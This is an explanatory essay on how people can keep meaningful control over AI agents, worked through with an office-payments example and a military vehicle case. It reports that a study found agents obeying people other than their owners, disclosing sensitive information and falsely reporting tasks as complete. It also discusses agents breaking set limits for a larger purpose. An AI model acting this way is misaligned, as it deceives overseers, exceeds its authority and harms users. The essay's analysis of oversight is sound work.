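She could make the agent pause after an initial batch of payments. A pause after 20 would limit the damage, but there is a 54% chance that none of those 20 contains a mistake, which would falsely reassure her. The first 100 payments have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but by then about three would be wrong. Even then she has to find out about the mistake, and although a supplier who wasn't paid will complain, one who was paid twice may not.

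Pauses can do much more harm in war. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that direct human control sacrifices the speed that makes armed forces want autonomous systems. If a machine needs a constant link to its operator, the enemy can also try to disrupt that link.

### Many reasonable steps to a bad result

Settling one disputed invoice may take the agent 50 steps, such as finding an order, writing to a supplier and interpreting the reply. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent handles only about 61% of disputes without a mistake.

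A subtler problem arises when an agent's actions are each defensible but together produce a result its user would object to. Baum and colleagues return to the research-group leader whose agent handles her email. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She is committed to supervising them and would object to this pattern, which she couldn't see from any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each has a plausible reason to see it, but the confidential work then circulates more widely than she would allow.

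The agent responds to proximal reasons, such as a full calendar, but not to her distal ones. Tracing the outcome to a person is also difficult, because nobody decided to neglect the students. If she approved every message, she would gain little from having an agent, but if she looked only at monthly totals, the students would already have missed supervision by then.

Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for failures in working agents. They found agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and reported tasks as complete when they weren't. Because the study was looking for failures, it can't establish how common they are. But the false reports matter to anyone who plans to supervise an agent by reading its own account of its work. And if an agent may obey people who have no authority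 over it, its user can't assume it will keep to the limits she writes down, so somebody has to test whether it does.

### Rules for how a system may change

Some researchers want to deal with unpredictable systems by building moral reasoning into them, so that they keep themselves within moral limits. Van de Poel rejects this for two reasons. First, nobody yet fully understands human moral capacities, and artificial ones are far from ready. If responsible AI depended on artificial moral capacities, we would have to stop using AI until they were ready. Second, adding moral reasoning would make a system more complex, and complex systems with closely connected parts tend to fail in unexpected ways.

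Language models have become fluent in discussing moral problems since Van de Poel wrote this in 2023. But Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which such models did well on ready-made ethical stories but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features from many other details. An agent with 600 invoices needs that skill. The argument from complexity is less conclusive, because a collision avoidance system makes an aircraft more complex but can still make it safer.

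Van de Poel proposes *meta-values*, which govern how a system may change rather than what it does at a given moment. His candidates include transparency, accountability, reversibility and adaptability. Designers would build these in as fixed constraints so that the system can't lose them as it learns. The firm's agent could store earlier versions of itself and a record of what changed its behaviour. In June, the manager could then find out why it had stopped asking for proof of delivery and restore the January version. Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because what they require depends more on context and may change over time, so designers would deal with them separately for each system.

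Van de Poel also wants AI systems to leave people room to intervene in ways the designers didn't plan. Engineers often try to remove this freedom. For instance, the chain of a chainsaw moves only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which makes it harder to saw off a hand. He accepts this for chainsaws, but thinks people need more freedom with a system that may change in unexpected ways.

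Because nobody can foresee every effect, he recommends treating the introduction of AI as an experiment on society. People should ask whether a particular experiment is acceptable, accept some risk, and set up rules and institutions for learning from the results.

This may not count as control. Van de Poel admits that the approach guarantees neither full control nor the prevention of all harm, and aims only to keep systems from getting out of control. Meaningful human control also has to prevent unwanted outcomes, but meta-values mainly prevent them from happening again. He requires that people be able to reverse changes in the system, but not all the consequences of those changes, so restoring the January version doesn't recover the money that the June version paid out.

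For the building firm, correcting the agent's mistakes may be almost as good as preventing them, as long as the first losses are small. With a weapon, correction comes too late for the first victims. Whether a correctable system is under control therefore depends on how much harm it can do before anyone corrects it. None of the meta-values limits this harm directly, so an experiment also needs a cap on it, such as a maximum the agent can pay out in a day. Whoever runs the experiment also needs to justify it to outsiders such as the suppliers, who never agreed to take part.

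### Deciding before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which the supervisor does most of her work before the agent starts and after it finishes. They draw on Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer of automation research, who divided supervision into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. People find monitoring the hardest to keep up, and close monitoring defeats the purpose of an agent. The supervisor should therefore put more effort into planning, teaching and learning.

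Managers have always delegated work in this way, but a human assistant picks up many of a manager's unstated commitments from training, colleagues and conversation. An AI agent has no reliable equivalent to these sources, so its user has to write down more of these commitments. The resulting normative agenda has four kinds of content.

| Part of the agenda | What the office manager might write |
|---|---|
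| Purposes | Clear the backlog, starting with the smallest suppliers |
| Limits of authority | Pay no more than €2,000 at once or €20,000 a day |
| Considerations | Small suppliers need prompt payment; the firm can't afford to pay false invoices |
| Conditions for handing back | The invoice doesn't match an order, or a supplier threatens to sue |

The agenda serves tracking if the agent's behaviour changes whenever the manager changes what she has written. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build restrictions into its software or impose limits from outside. The bank could enforce the daily limit even if the agent misunderstood everything else, but it cannot enforce the considerations, so following them depends on how well the agent interprets them.

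Tracing requires the manager to know what she has authorised, inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues add that she has *strict moral answerability*, meaning that she owes an explanation to the people the agent harms even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The company that supplied the agent may be answerable too, but this doesn't reduce what the manager owes, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them.

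This seems right about what people owe one another. A supplier who loses money deserves an answer from somebody, even if nobody is to blame. Baum and colleagues accept that people keep their claim to an answer even when the person in charge can't reconstruct what the agent did. In such cases, it is clear that the manager has to answer, but she may have nothing useful to say.

Answerability isn't evidence of control either, because the owner could make the manager answer for an agent that she never had time to inspect. Baum and colleagues therefore insist that organisations treat time for inspection as essential. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which agendas and inspection records satisfy an auditor but change nothing. A simple check would be to ask the manager what she last changed in the agenda and which of the agent's actions led her to change it.

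The account also covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave for later work cases where agents negotiate with each other or several people share the supervision. If the owner and the bookkeeper can also instruct the firm's agent, the account doesn't settle whose agenda the agent should follow.

Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should postpone using agents for high-risk purposes until it is possible to write an agenda that preserves the reasons behind the rules, check the agent's work against it and revise it reliably. They think the record so far suggests that current agents don't meet these requirements. One study designed to find failures is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but when a mistake could ruin someone's life, it is reasonable to expect the organisation to prove that the agent is ready.

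### An invoice nobody planned for

On Thursday afternoon the agent reaches an invoice for €1,800 from a roofer who has worked for the firm for years. The invoice matches an order, and the site foreman has confirmed the work, but it gives a new bank account. In her email, the roofer explains that the old account was in her late husband's name and that she needs the money on Friday to pay her two employees. The manager is travelling and unreachable until Monday.

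The agenda doesn't mention bank details. If the agent follows the agenda literally, it pays the invoice, which matches an order, is below the limit and comes from a small supplier. If a fraudster wrote the email, the money is probably lost. If the agent stops at anything unusual, an honest supplier may be unable to pay her staff. Both considerations in the agenda apply, and the manager hasn't ranked them because she didn't foresee this case.

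She could have told the agent to hand back unusual cases, but this works only if the agent recognises that a new account number matters in a way that a new letterhead doesn't. An instruction about changed bank details would be more reliable, but somebody has to think of it first. The manager will no doubt add one on Monday, as revision is meant to work, but that is too late to help the roofer on Friday.

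The best solution is for the agent to hold the payment, which it can release at any time, and ask a deputy to call the number on the roofer's old invoices. A five-minute call can establish whether the roofer sent the email. If the manager has named the foreman as her deputy, a person learns the relevant fact while it can still affect the decision, as tracking requires. Tracing also holds if the foreman knows why a changed account is suspicious, accepts that the decision is his, and has the authority to release the money. This solution doesn't require a more capable agent, since most of what it depends on lies outside the software.

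If there is no deputy, the agent should probably still wait, because the firm can compensate the roofer for a late payment more easily than it can recover money from a thief. If the roofer's employees then go unpaid over the weekend, the manager owes the roofer an explanation, and perhaps an apology, for leaving an agent in charge of other people's money with nobody to ask.

### Command instead of control?

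Armed forces have long dealt with subordinates who can't ask for instructions. In *mission command*, a commander states the purpose of an operation, outlines the method and the desired result, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this approach to machines and to replace meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander puts concealment ahead of speed and chooses a partly hidden route. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle has to notify the commander and make a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander receives the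 news partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a good soldier. The detour was probably the right choice, since on an hour-long journey it would exceed the limit by little more than a minute. But the commander had no say when the vehicle left the track, and approval afterwards doesn't change that. The order was also unclear about whether the vehicle should wait for a reply after sending its recommendation. One more sentence could have settled this in advance, for example by allowing the vehicle, when out of contact, to add up to 10% to the journey but not to increase the risk of detection.

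A good purpose can seem to justify breaking any limit. Saving the soldier is a more distal reason than keeping to the 5%, so a machine that always put distal reasons first would ignore the limit whenever the two conflicted. But limits often protect something the stated purpose leaves out, such as the safety of the soldiers who stay behind. An agent that reasoned the same way could disregard its payment limit when told to clear a backlog. Commanders and office managers therefore need to specify which limits may be broken, and for what reasons.

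Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. The Delft account has never required such oversight. Under that account, a commander has meaningful human control of a vehicle, even from far away, if it reliably follows the commander's reasons and the commander understands its limits and can fairly be held responsible for its use. Command is therefore a way of achieving control rather than an alternative to it.

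Disagreement remains about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of responsibility because human decisions always lead up to a machine's deployment, and they place accountability at the level of the military unit. But there was also a chain of decisions in the case where the programmers understood a weapon and the commanders overrated it, and tracing still failed. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to train with their machines, which would help, but they also recognise that soldiers may misunderstand a machine that behaves like a teammate. In another of their examples, a supply vehicle keeps following one sergeant because of a software quirk, which the soldiers could easily mistake for loyalty.

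### When people find out what they want by seeing it

An agenda and a commander's order both depend on people being able to state their most important reasons in advance, which they often can't do in creative work. Cao therefore proposes *dynamic-reflexive tracking* for artists who use generative AI, with four conditions. First, the artist's reasons can form and change during the work. Second, she considers these changes and accepts or rejects them, if only by sensing that something is wrong. Third, her new reasons affect what happens next. Fourth, she can refuse the direction the system offers and take one it didn't suggest. Cao also keeps a minimal form of tracing, in which an identifiable person understands what the AI contributed and can answer for the main choices.

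Human control here is meant to preserve authorship rather than prevent harm, so the amount of automation matters little. Someone who can't draw may leave all the drawing to the software and still be the author if her judgement determines the theme, the structure and what counts as good enough. Typing a hundred prompts may not make someone the author if they only react to whatever appears.

An artist could see a striking picture and then claim that she intended it all along. Cao answers this objection by counting a reason only if it made a difference during the work. For example, if an artist says her picture is about loneliness, rejecting a prettier version because it showed a crowd is some evidence for her claim. Cao suggests that future studies compare what artists say with their revisions and rejected versions.

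People form new reasons during other kinds of work too. The office manager didn't know how she wanted the agent to treat a changed bank account until the roofer's invoice came up.

An artist can easily throw away a bad picture, whereas the firm may never recover a payment. People can safely work out their reasons as they go only while the results are provisional. The firm could make more of its results provisional by having the agent prepare each day's payments in the afternoon and the bank release them the next morning, after someone has looked at any that differ from past payments. An attack can't be provisional, so a commander has to settle the important reasons beforehand. If she can't, she has good grounds for not delegating the attack.
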